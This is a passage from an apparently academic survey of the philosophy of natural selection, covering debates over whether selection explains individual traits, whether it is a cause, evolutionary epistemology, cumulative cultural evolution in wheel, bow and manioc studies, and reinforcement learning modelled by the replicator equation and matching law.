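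Richard Dawkins had illustrated the same idea two years earlier, in *The Blind Watchmaker*, with a program that produces a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Each of the line's 28 characters could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings. A computer that typed a billion random strings a second would need nearly 4 × 10²³ years on average to produce the right one. Dawkins's program starts with a random string, makes many copies with occasional random errors, keeps the copy most like the line, and repeats the process with that copy. In three runs, it reached the line after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

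The program is so much faster than random typing because it rewards partial matches. If someone told us whether each letter was right, we could find the line in at most 28 × 27 = 756 guesses by working on one position at a time. If the program rewarded only a complete match, it would do no better than random typing.

Dawkins admits that the program is misleading, because it compares every string with a distant target and evolution has none. A string with ten correct letters is still nonsense, and it survives only because the programmer chose the target phrase in advance. In nature, selection keeps an early stage of an eye only if it is useful at the time, or at least not harmful. So the program shows how quickly selection can reach an improbable result along a path of small improvements, but not that such paths exist. The population stuck at ab in the earlier example had no such path, because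 each mutation was harmful without the other.

Neander's argument doesn't require a target, because in the calculation above A only has to be useful when it arises. Selection can therefore help explain why chameleon tongues exist at all, not just why they are common among chameleons. Defenders of the negative view can accept this. Birch even defines the view as allowing selection to explain both the origin and the spread of a type of trait. Sober had asked about the traits of individuals, and Denis Walsh, who defended him in 1998, complained that Neander had misrepresented the debate by making the origin of traits the central issue.

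### Could the same organism have been different?

Birch shows that one argument for the view that selection explains individuals as well as populations must be flawed. On this argument, past selection for opposable thumbs helps explain why a woman's ancestors had children. Whatever explains that also helps explain why she exists, and whatever explains why she exists helps explain why she has thumbs. Birch points out that if having an appendix also helped her ancestors to reproduce, the same steps imply that selection for the appendix helps explain why she has thumbs.

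Sober argues that when we ask why an individual has thumbs, we want to know why she has thumbs *rather than* something else. He says his sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert, but not why the waiter brings him cake rather than ice cream. In the same way, selection might explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another.

In 1995 Sober used a small family tree to argue that selection never explains why an individual has one trait rather than another. Each organism has a single parent and is either G or B. Selection favours G, so a B organism leaves no offspring while a G organism has two, both G. Sober argues that different selection could have changed whether these two offspring existed, but not which trait they had. If selection had favoured B, their parent might have died without having them. If it had them anyway, they would still have inherited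 G.

Joel Pust noticed a gap in this argument in 2001. If selection had favoured B, perhaps one of the two offspring would still have existed, but as the child of the B organism. To rule this out, Sober has to assume that an organism couldn't have had different parents, an assumption called origin essentialism. The philosopher Saul Kripke had defended it for people, asking how Elizabeth II could have been the same woman if she had come from a totally different sperm and egg. Pust accepted the assumption. Walsh had already argued that the number of genes behind a trait makes no difference. Walsh says that changing only the selection would not change an individual's genotype.

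Sexual reproduction makes the assumption harder to defend. Mohan Matthen gave an example in 1999, adapted here to hares. Suppose brown fur is dominant over white, and foxes kill the only male with two copies of the brown gene. A white female then mates with a white male and has a white leveret. If the foxes had killed the white male instead, she would have mated with the brown one, and the same egg might have grown into a brown leveret. If that brown leveret would have been the same individual as the white one, selection by foxes helps explain why the leveret is white rather than brown. Kripke's question doesn't settle whether they would have been the same individual, because only the sperm is different.

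Matthen thinks population genetics doesn't need a doctrine about which leveret is which, so Sober isn't entitled to assume one. Tim Lewens answered in 2001 that sex makes no real difference to Sober's argument. Nanay rejects the negative view, but in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (2005) he agrees with Lewens and Pust that Matthen's case is inconclusive.

Nanay relies on scarcity instead. When food is limited, every brown hare that dies leaves more for the others, so selection against brown hares may have helped a white hare's mother survive. Ulrich Stegmann granted in 2010 that selection helps explain the mother's survival, but he replied that if she had died young, her offspring would never have existed, rather than being born brown.

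### Birch's objection to the test

Birch grants, for the sake of argument, that an organism could not have had different parents. He attacks Sober's test, which says that selection explains why an organism is G rather than B only if different selection would have made that organism B.

In Birch's example, a man wants to travel from London to Paris, but fallen leaves have blocked the track at the London end and a drivers' strike has stopped the trains at the Paris end. If either obstacle had been removed, the other would still have stopped him. Under the test, then, neither obstacle would help explain why he is stuck in London.

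The test goes wrong in biology for the same reason. Suppose a dark moth has dark parents and lives where birds eat every pale moth before it can breed. If its parents had carried the pale gene, they would have died young and the moth would not have existed, so it is false that the moth would have been pale. The test then implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

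Birch prefers a method that the philosopher Michael Strevens published in 2008, which is to describe the most plausible way the alternative could have happened and then list what would have had to be different. For the traveller, the list contains both the leaves and the strike. Birch then applies the method to a population of asexual organisms that begins with type AB, where Ab and aB are less fit, and asks why a certain organism a few generations later is AB rather than ab. For it to be ab, two mutations would have had to occur among its ancestors, and selection would have had to fail to eliminate the ancestors with only one of them. Selection is on the list, so it helps explain why the organism is AB rather than ab.

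This method supports the positive view only for some contrasts. It works best when a lineage could reach the alternative only through unfit intermediates, as when we ask why a bat has fur rather than feathers or why an insect resembles a stick rather than a leaf. In Sober's family tree, by contrast, a single mutation could have given a G parent a B offspring without any change in selection, so on Strevens's method too, selection probably doesn't explain why the offspring are G.

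A defender of Sober could also repair the test. The revised test would ask whether changing a factor would turn one outcome into the other under at least some arrangement of the other factors. The leaves pass, because without the strike they determine whether the man stays in London or reaches Paris. The parents' genes pass as well, because without the birds they determine whether the moth is dark or pale. But selection still fails, because the birds never turn a dark moth into a pale one. If the parents have the dark gene, any offspring will be dark whatever the birds do, and if the parents have the pale gene, the birds determine whether there is a pale moth or no moth.

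Birch therefore shows that the test Sober's side used fails, but he doesn't refute the idea behind it. His examples show that selection can help explain why an alternative never came about. Whether that also explains why an individual has one trait rather than another depends on how much we require of an explanation. The repaired test also assumes that the moth's parents are fixed. If the same moth could have had another father, the birds might have changed its colour by eating some males and not others.

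### What both sides assume about identity

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that the positive view requires a theory of identity, as the negative view does. Many people in this debate had thought that only the negative view required one, and they counted that against it. Anyone who says that this hare would have been brown under different selection must explain what makes the imagined brown hare the same animal as the real white one. Having the same parents is not enough, since siblings share parents. Helgeson finds the same gap in Birch's argument, because Birch never explains why the ab organism in the imagined history is the same individual as the AB organism in the real one.

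We can usually ignore such questions. If a runner says that she would have finished a race if she had trained harder, the imagined finisher and the real runner share a past up to the point where the training changed. But some claims of this kind fail. Helgeson imagines explaining why he got to work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 by saying that he woke up that morning instead of dying in his sleep. To support this, he offers imaginary security footage from the history in which he died, supposedly showing him arriving at 9:30, but the person in the footage is his colleague Charlotte.

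We can use continuity with an earlier life to tell that Charlotte isn't Helgeson, but not to tell which hare is which. If selection had been different for a hundred generations, the two histories would have separated long before either hare was born, so the hares would have no shared past life to which we could trace them.

Helgeson suggests that many defenders of the positive view were answering a different question: why an animal has a trait, not why it has that trait instead of another. If so, the two sides may both be right. However, reconciling them this way brings back the problem of the thumbs and the appendix. If we don't specify an alternative trait, anything that helped a hare's ancestors survive, including their good hearing, seems to help explain its fur.

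Asking narrower questions avoids this.

| Question | Does selection help answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why are most hares here white? | Yes, on both views |
| Why did a complex trait such as the chameleon's tongue ever arise? | Yes, if it evolved through several useful steps |
| Why does this hare exist? | Yes, because selection affected which of its possible ancestors reproduced |
| Why is this hare white rather than brown? | Sober says no, and Matthen says it can |
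| Why does this bat have fur rather than feathers? | Sober says no, and Birch says yes |

Neander and Sober conflict less sharply once we separate these questions, because her best argument is about where complex traits come from and his is about a particular animal. The questions about this hare and this bat remain open, and more biology probably won't settle them, because the two sides agree about what happened but disagree about identity and explanation.

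Biologists may not need to settle whether selection explains individuals or only populations. They can explain why a chameleon is well adapted by saying that cumulative selection produced a lineage with the right genes and that this chameleon inherited them, without deciding whether the same chameleon could have been badly adapted.

### Is selection a cause at all?

The argument over individuals assumes that selection explains at least some facts about populations. But it might do so without causing anything. In *The Trials of Life*, Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002) think selection and drift explain changes in a population by describing its statistical structure, not by identifying what caused them. They reject the description, common among biologists, of selection as a force that pushes a population in one direction while drift pushes it in another.

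Suppose 60 of 100 white hares survive the winter, but only 40 of 100 brown ones. Foxes caught some of the hares that died, and others froze or starved. Once we have listed the causes of every death, the difference between 60% and 40% doesn't seem to be another cause. Similarly, insurers use life tables to predict how many customers will die, but the tables don't cause any of the deaths.

If this is right, Sober's conclusion is easier to accept, because an insurance table doesn't explain why a particular customer died. But his argument doesn't depend on this view, since he treats selection as a cause.

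One of the better arguments for the statistical view concerns drift, and Walsh set out a version of it in 2007. Suppose two valleys each contain 100 white hares, and we expect 60 in each to survive, but 66 survive in one and 54 in the other. If we treat the valleys as two populations, both have drifted. If we treat them as one population, 120 of the 200 hares have survived, exactly as we expected, so there has been no drift. The same hares lived and died for the same reasons on both descriptions, so drift can hardly be something that acted on them. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017), in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, hold that selection and drift are not separate causes, each responsible for part of a population's change.

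The equations fit this reading well. For example, the selection term in the Price equation is a covariance, and it has the same value whatever produced it.

Millstein (2006) argues in *Natural Selection as a Population-Level Causal Process* that selection is a cause that works at the level of the population. Physical differences between organisms cause differences in their reproductive success under selection but are irrelevant under drift. Selection requires a population because a lone white hare that escapes a fox has no other hares to outreproduce. Millstein has also argued that biologists can't draw a population's boundaries wherever they like, because its members affect one another's survival and reproduction. On this view, if hares in the two valleys never meet or compete, they are two populations, and both have drifted.

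In *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, Reisman and Forber (2004) propose that A is a cause of B if we can systematically change A and thereby change B. They argue that selection and drift both meet this practical test.

In 1957, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky reported an experiment on 20 fruit fly populations that all began with equal shares of two versions of a chromosome. Ten populations started with 4,000 flies each and ten with only 20, but all soon grew large. After about a year and a half, the share of one version had fallen from 50% to between 20% and 35% in the populations with many founders, and to between 16% and 47% in those with few. That version became rarer in every population, as we would expect from selection. Its share varied more among the populations with few founders because of drift, which the experimenters had increased by starting them with fewer flies.

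Experimenters can also alter selection. In the 1940s Sewall Wright and Dobzhansky found that the shares of two chromosome versions in fly populations changed predictably at 25°C but hardly changed at about 16°C.

A defender of the statistical view can reply that temperature acts on individual flies. Warmth changes how long each fly lives and how many eggs it lays, which changes the population's statistics. On this view, if we could alter selection while holding all these individual facts fixed, nothing else would change. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober answered in 2007 that this test makes no sense, because nobody can alter selection while keeping fixed the facts that make it up. By the same standard, air pressure could never burst a tyre, since we can't change the pressure while every molecule goes on moving as before.

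The reply preserves selection as a cause but leaves open whether the causation occurs in populations or in individual organisms. Bourrat (2019), in *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals*, counts Frédéric Bouchard, Alex Rosenberg and Stuart Glennan among those who think it occurs in individuals. Glennan accepts that facts about a population can make a difference to how it evolves, but holds that only individual organisms produce the change. Millstein replied in 2013 that populations can produce change too, because in selection they behave as interacting wholes.

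Some of this dispute is about the word "selection", which can mean a statistical term in an equation or a causal process, such as foxes catching brown hares more often because the hares are easier to see. Nobody denies that this process happens. The substantive disagreement is about whether a population's make-up can be a cause, in addition to what each of its members does.

Frequency-dependent selection provides the best reason to think that selection can explain what happens to individuals. In the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, the same cooperator has 2.7 offspring on average when 90% of the population cooperates, but only 1.5 when half of it does. Selection raised the share of defectors, and there is good reason to call that share a cause of the cooperators' decline. A critic could say that a cooperator suffers only from the defectors it actually meets, and that the population's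 make-up adds nothing. But measles also passes from one person to another, and raising the share of vaccinated children in a town still protects those too young for the vaccine. Few doctors would hesitate to call the vaccination rate a cause of their safety, and there is as much reason to call the share of defectors a cause of the cooperators' decline.

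## What trial and error explains about human knowledge and technique

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that knowledge grows much as populations evolve. He claimed that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation, meaning variants produced without regard to which will succeed, and on keeping the ones that do. He meant this to cover both a rat learning a maze and a physicist devising a theory. In 1974 Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" for this approach, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* reports that he refused to be called its founder, because similar ideas had been appearing for a hundred years.

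Campbell starts from the fact that nobody can use knowledge they don't yet have. An inventor can draw on everything they already know, but beyond that they must try things without knowing which will work. Campbell calls such trials blind, though they need not be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a fixed order, but it is blind in this sense because the beam points in every direction whether or not anything is there.

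People rarely search blindly in every direction, as radar does, and Campbell explained this with a hierarchy of about ten levels. At the bottom, an organism moves about until it bumps into food. Higher levels include instinct, habit, memory, imitation and language, with science at the top. Each level stores the results of earlier trials and makes new ones easier. An animal with eyes can find a gap in a hedge by looking instead of walking into the hedge, and its eyes evolved through a long series of blind mutations, most of which failed.

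Suppose there is food in one of 100 holes. An animal without clues searches about 50 holes on average before finding it. If its sense of smell rules out 95 of them, the average falls to three. On Campbell's view, past selection produced the sense of smell that rules out the 95, and the animal searches the other five blindly.

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar picture of science. He thought scientists can't derive theories from observations, so they make bold guesses and then try to refute them. During the solar eclipse of 1919, for example, British astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Newton's theory implied a shift of 0.87 seconds of arc at the sun's edge, and Einstein's implied twice as much. The results favoured Einstein, but for Popper this meant only that Einstein's theory had passed a test that Newton's failed. Popper thought an amoeba and Einstein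 both learn by trial and error, but the amoeba may die of its mistakes, while Einstein could criticise his theories and discard the mistaken ones without risking his life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* points out a tension in this picture. People usually think of science as converging on the truth, but evolution produces diversity and makes progress only locally, if at all. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin accepted that standards of rationality are also local and evolving, which seems to leave science without a goal.

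Selection among theories should produce cumulative progress if a winner's advantage is about the same whichever rival it meets, as with Lenski's bacteria. Starlight bends by the same amount however many physicists accept Einstein's theory, so a theory that predicts the bending better keeps that advantage. But people also adopt beliefs because their neighbours hold them, and a belief that spreads this way has an advantage only while it is common. Science should therefore progress to the extent that scientists choose theories by testing them.

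### Are scientists' guesses blind?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in 1980 that scientists think up hypotheses to solve particular problems, whereas mutations don't occur because an organism needs them. In the 1840s, for instance, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that spot on the first night he searched. A point picked at random from the whole sky would have had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being that close.

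In 2010 the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner made the objection more precise by distinguishing three meanings of "blind". Variation is random if every variant is equally likely, unjustified if nobody can know in advance that a variant is right, and undirected if whatever produces the variants has no connection with what makes them succeed. Darwin's theory concerns undirected variation. Le Verrier's guess was unjustified in her sense, since it could have been wrong, but it was clearly directed, because the theory of gravity that led him to it also made it likely to succeed.

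Campbell replied to this kind of objection that earlier blind trials had produced the guidance. Le Verrier could rely on Newton's theory because it had already survived many tests. Beyond that knowledge, he had no advantage over anyone else. In 1859 he used the same method on Mercury, whose orbit was also drifting unexpectedly, and proposed another undiscovered planet, closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier could not have predicted from what he knew that his method would work for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

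Whether this reply saves Campbell's thesis depends on what he means by it. If he means only that guesses can't draw on knowledge nobody has, he is right by definition, and the thesis is empty. If he means that scientists' guesses are blind, Neptune is a counterexample. If he means that all guidance ultimately comes from blind trials, he is making a substantial historical claim, and the reply supports it. But Newton had guidance too, from Kepler and Galileo among others, so we might have to go back to the evolution of brains and senses to find trials that were blind in Darwin's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that explaining how brains evolved by selection gives us no reason to think that theories grow by selection. So the reply probably saves Campbell's claim about the origin of guidance, but not the claim that scientists find new ideas blindly.

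One way out is to treat blindness as a matter of degree. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by its initial probability p, its usefulness u and the thinker's prior knowledge v of how useful it is. All three run from 0 to 1. He then defines

sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Suppose an engineer's usual solution comes to mind 90% of the time (p = 0.9), works perfectly (u = 1), and he was already nearly sure that it would (v = 0.9). The solution's sightedness is 0.81 and its creativity is 0.01. An equally useful idea with p and v both at 0.1 has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81. The formulas allow for partly guided guesses, as most guesses probably are. But Simonton defines the terms so that creative ideas count as blind, so the formulas aren't evidence that creative people work blindly.

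Gabora (2013) doubts that creative thought involves selection. When a painter makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standard by which he judges the next, so the sketches, unlike members of one generation, don't compete under the same conditions. Changing standards alone don't rule out selection, since the best throat colour for a side-blotched lizard also changes, but the lizards compete at the same time, whereas the sketches are made one after another. Gabora's objection seems stronger against a theory of how one artist thinks than against a theory of science, where several groups often defend rival theories at once.

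### Why current science succeeds

Scientific realists think that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

Bas van Fraassen, who rejects realism, answered in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that selection explains why scientific theories predict well. We can explain why mice run from cats without supposing that a mouse recognises the cat as its enemy, because animals that failed to cope with their enemies died out. In the same way, scientists dropped the theories that made bad predictions, so it is hardly surprising that the theories they still hold predict well. This explanation doesn't require any of the theories to be true.

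Realists reply that van Fraassen has explained why we hold successful theories but not why any given theory succeeds, just as Sober's admission rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read but not why Sam can. The reply is strongest when a theory makes new predictions. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, and we dismiss everyone who makes a mistake. On average, one person will be left, with a perfect record. Selection fully explains why the person left has such a record, but their chance of guessing the eleventh toss is still only one half. Newton's theory did much better at new predictions. Astronomers had kept it because it worked for the planets and comets they knew about, and it then led them to discover Neptune.

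Van Fraassen says that the surviving theories are the ones that captured real regularities in nature, so they will keep succeeding as long as those regularities continue. That explains why Newton's theory kept working, but the explanation depends on how the theory fits the world rather than on what happened to its rivals. Realists will also ask why the theory fits so well, but van Fraassen doesn't think that needs a scientific explanation.

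Brad Wray defended van Fraassen in 2007 by pointing to the many successful theories that eventually failed. Such failures are to be expected if theories succeed because scientists eliminated the others, since a theory that passes today's tests may fail tomorrow's. They are hard to explain if theories succeed because they are true. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict where Neptune would be found, but the theory could not account for about 43 seconds of arc per century in the drift of Mercury's orbit.

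A realist can answer that Newton's theory is approximately true, and that its errors are largest where gravity is strong, as it is close to the sun. This explains both the theory's success with Neptune and its failure with Mercury. Wray's argument therefore works best against realists who credit success to truth without qualification. Elimination explains why textbooks contain so few theories that make bad predictions. But to explain why a surviving theory keeps working, we have to consider what it gets right, and selection can't settle whether that must include anything unobservable.

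### A wheel that got faster

Similar questions about tools are easier to test, because we can measure how well a tool works and ask its makers what they understand. In an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues reported in 2019, French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, but a weight further out at the top or on the downhill side gives it a better start, so the fastest wheels balance these two effects.

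The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed at the end of their turn | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
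| Time to cover one metre at that speed | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct predictions out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The highest possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so roughly 70% of the possible improvement came over four handovers, while understanding stayed the same.

In 14 more chains, the students could also pass on a short written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the position of the hub weights and the advantage of an unbalanced wheel. Students whose theory covered only one of these factors mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory.

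The students had some useful intuitions to guide their search, though. They tended to put extra weight in the part of the wheel where it helps, and Derex and colleagues think that these intuitions sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore suggests that a tool can improve while its makers' understanding doesn't, but it doesn't show that a tool can improve without any understanding.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak's group in Lyon pointed out a possible flaw in the test: students could also answer "no difference", which was never correct. A student who assumed that the three answers were correct equally often would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The group built its own wheel, wrote new tests without this option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

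Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They also removed the "no difference" answer, but test scores rose only slightly and had no connection with the speed of people's wheels. The written theories did improve over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels wrote better ones. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong thing, because people had practised building wheels but then had to compare them instead. They also doubt that we can learn much about early technology from the task, since participants moved sliders on a screen and many didn't notice the real wheel at first.

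The link between good theories and fast wheels doesn't show which produced the other. People wrote their theories after they finished building, so someone who inherited two fast arrangements could have described what they had in common without needing the theory to build a fast wheel. It would be useful to add chains in which a computer makes small random changes and keeps whichever wheel is faster. Comparing these with the human chains would show how much of the improvement comes from selection alone and how much from people's ideas about where the weights should go.

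Researchers also disagree about how improvements pass from one person to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review, holds that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for culture to accumulate improvements. Osiurak's group suspects that people often reconstruct a good solution by reasoning instead. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, the group gave participants only partial or degraded information about their predecessors' work, and the participants' solutions still improved and grew more alike. Exact copying can't explain this result, because the participants had too little information to copy exactly.

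### Bows and manioc

The Hadza of northern Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows, and boys start making their own bows as young as three. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported what skilled Hadza bow-makers know about how a bow works. They interviewed 64 men aged 15 to 77 in five camps, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), and asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw or the string sat further from the wood.

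The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men didn't know significantly more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert on the mechanics. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than any attempt to make the bow perform better.

People can therefore make an excellent bow, and teach others to make one, with only partial knowledge of why it works. This doesn't show that the bow evolved without insight, because the interviews cover only today's makers. An earlier maker may have understood a feature that later makers kept copying after they had forgotten the reason for it. A maker may also have practical knowledge that he can't put into words in an interview. Harris doesn't regard the two explanations as rivals, and thinks some features of Hadza bows and arrows depend more on causal knowledge than others do.

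In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a technique whose benefit is much harder for its users to discover. Bitter manioc is a root crop that releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. If a cook only boiled the roots, most of the bitter taste would go and nobody would be sick that evening, so the other steps would seem pointless. But eating small doses of cyanide for years can cause goitre or paralysis of the legs.

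A single household could hardly learn this from experience, as some invented figures show. Suppose that skipping the extra steps gives each person a 1% chance per year of lasting illness. A cook who skips them for a year when feeding a family of six has a 94% chance of seeing no harm. If a village of 500 people skips them for ten years, about 50 will fall ill. Trial and error can reveal the danger at that scale, even if no one in the village works out the cause.

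The danger is well established. During a drought in northern Mozambique in 1981, hungry families shortened their usual processing of bitter manioc, and doctors recorded more than a thousand cases of leg paralysis. It is less certain how the Tukanoan method arose, because nobody watched it happen. Selection could have produced it only if families with thorough methods left more descendants who kept to them, or if people copied their healthier neighbours. Some steps may have begun for another reason, such as making flour that keeps well, and removed the cyanide by luck. In that case, selection explains why the steps lasted but not why people first took them.

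### Where insight is needed

In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) divides technical progress into two kinds. People can improve a tool without changing the physical effects it relies on, as the students did with the wheel, or they can bring in a new effect. For example, a spear-thrower works by leverage alone, while a bow also stores energy in bent wood.

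Derex thinks the first kind needs little insight. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the familiar f-shape, which doubled the power of the air resonance. The holes then grew about 30% longer over another two centuries, which added roughly 60% more power. The rate of change fits a process in which makers copied instruments imperfectly and kept the more powerful ones, although he grants that some makers may have experimented on purpose. Even pigeons can make this kind of progress. When researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a novice, the pairs found increasingly direct routes home and did better than pairs that stayed together.

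Progress of this kind stops when the design reaches its best form. A pigeon's route, for example, can't improve on a straight line. To go further, people usually have to combine effects that are useless separately. Springy wood is useless to a hunter until he adds a string and an arrow, and making all three takes time that he could have spent hunting. The population stuck at ab faced the same difficulty. Selection can't preserve half a bow because the whole one would be useful, but a person who can imagine the finished bow has a reason to keep working on it.

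Some inventions may not have required such a leap. A chimpanzee that has learned to crack nuts with a stone may discover by accident that a hard surface underneath works better, so each step is useful on its own. If people were already using small bows to spin drills, the hunting bow was a shorter step too. How much insight an invention needed therefore depends on whether useful intermediate steps led to it, which archaeologists can sometimes find out.

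Campbell would say that imagining a bow is also trial and error, done in thought, where mistakes do little harm. He may be right, but the inventor chooses among his imagined bows using his own understanding of wood and string, and unless that understanding is roughly right, he will keep the wrong designs.

Insight can also help people copy what others have made. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which reports an experiment on basket-making, suggests that someone who found a discarded tool next to the remains of a meal could work out what it was for and how to make another. This is less plausible when the product doesn't show how it was made. Someone could probably learn to weave a basket by taking one apart, but couldn't tell from a piece of manioc bread that the cook had left the fibre standing for two days.

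## Do animals that learn by reward maximise it?

An animal that learns alone can learn only from its own mistakes, unlike a cook who copies her neighbours. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put food outside. Each box opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to do the right thing. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time and 7 seconds on its 24th attempt. The times fell unevenly over many trials, so Thorndike doubted that the cats had worked out how the boxes opened. He instead proposed the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where that action has had a satisfying result.

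B. F. Skinner, who called this strengthening "reinforcement", argued in a 1981 article that it is selection within a lifetime. A rat seems to press a lever in order to get food, much as an eye seems to exist in order to see. Skinner thought past events explain both. The rat presses the lever often now because earlier presses produced food.

### What reinforcement copies

In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) examined how closely evolution, the immune system and learning by reward resemble one another. They looked for the same repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment in all three.

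| | Evolution | Immune system | Learning by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes and the organisms they build | Immune cells and their antibodies | Ways of acting |
| What selects | The organism's surroundings | The invading substance an antibody binds to | The results of the action |
| What makes the copies | Genes | Dividing immune cells | Unclear, but presumably something in the nervous system |
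| Do offspring inherit the change? | Yes | No | No |

Learning fits the third row worst. One lever press doesn't produce the next the way a wolf produces a cub. Something in the rat must persist between presses, but it doesn't have to copy itself.

The comparison also requires treating behaviour as a population. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* argues that only a change in the make-up of such a population can count as descent with modification. A reward makes presses more common in the rat's later behaviour without changing the press that earned it, just as foxes make white hares more common without turning any hare white.

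### From rewards to the replicator equation

We can leave open what the nervous system copies and look only at how often an animal performs each action. In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a simple rule for this. A learner chooses each action with some probability, and every reward u is a number between 0 and 1. If the learner's probability of choosing an action is p, and it chooses that action and receives u, the probability rises to

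p + u(1 − p)

The probability of every other action shrinks by the fraction u, so that the total remains one.

The expected change follows in two steps. With probability pᵢ the learner chooses action i, and pᵢ rises by uᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With probability pⱼ it chooses some other action j, and pᵢ falls by uⱼpᵢ. Adding these up gives

expected change in pᵢ = pᵢuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ Σ pⱼuⱼ (summing over the other actions) = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

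where ū is the learner's average reward. This is the replicator equation, with an action's probability in place of a type's share and its reward in place of fitness. If two actions each have a probability of 50% and their rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, the better action's probability should rise by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.55) = 0.025.

No single learner follows this average. After one trial, its probability of choosing the better action is either 0.8 or 0.25, not 0.525. It may even get stuck on the worse action. Each time it chooses that action, its probability of choosing the better one halves, so the chance that it never chooses the better one is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%. This randomness is the counterpart of drift, and smaller steps reduce its effect as larger populations reduce the effect of drift. Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that the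 learning process converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, as the steps become very small and the trials very frequent.

The result has the same limits as the equation. An action the learner never tries stays at zero, however rewarding it would be. If the rewards are fixed, average reward is expected to rise, here by 0.0025, again equal to the variance. But if an action's reward depends on how often the learner has been choosing it, average reward can fall while the learner keeps shifting to the action with the higher reward.

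### Matching and melioration

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied rewards of this kind with pigeons. In his best-known procedure, from 1961, a pigeon could peck either of two keys, and a timer made food available on each key at irregular intervals. Once food was available, the next peck on that key delivered it. Herrnstein found that the pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to the food they got. If two thirds of the food came from the left key, about two thirds of the pecks went there. This is the matching law:

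pecks on A / all pecks = food from A / all food

Herrnstein (1990), in his review *Rational Choice Theory*, counted several hundred experiments, most of them on animals, that approximately agree with the matching law. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* reports that rats preferred the richer of two levers by less than the law predicts, and that this deviation is common.

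Herrnstein and William Vaughan suggested in 1980 that animals match because they keep shifting towards whichever option pays better at the moment. They called this melioration. What counts is the local rate, which is the reward an animal has obtained from an option divided by the time it spent on that option. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives their equation for two options, where p₁ is the share of choices going to option 1 and v₁ and v₂ are the local rates:

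dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

The function f increases with the difference and is zero when the rates are equal. For two types, the replicator equation is dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁)(w₁ − w₂), so both processes always move in the same direction. Both stop when the two options or types do equally well, or when one has displaced the other. If two options give the same reward per minute spent on them, the animal's time on each is proportional to the reward it gets there, which is the matching law.

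Melioration can be costly. Suppose a learner spends a share x of its time on option A and the rest on B, and that time spent on A lowers what both options pay. A pays 6 − 4x per hour and B pays 4 − 4x. Total income is then

x(6 − 4x) + (1 − x)(4 − 4x) = 4 − 2x

| Share of time on A | A pays | B pays | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
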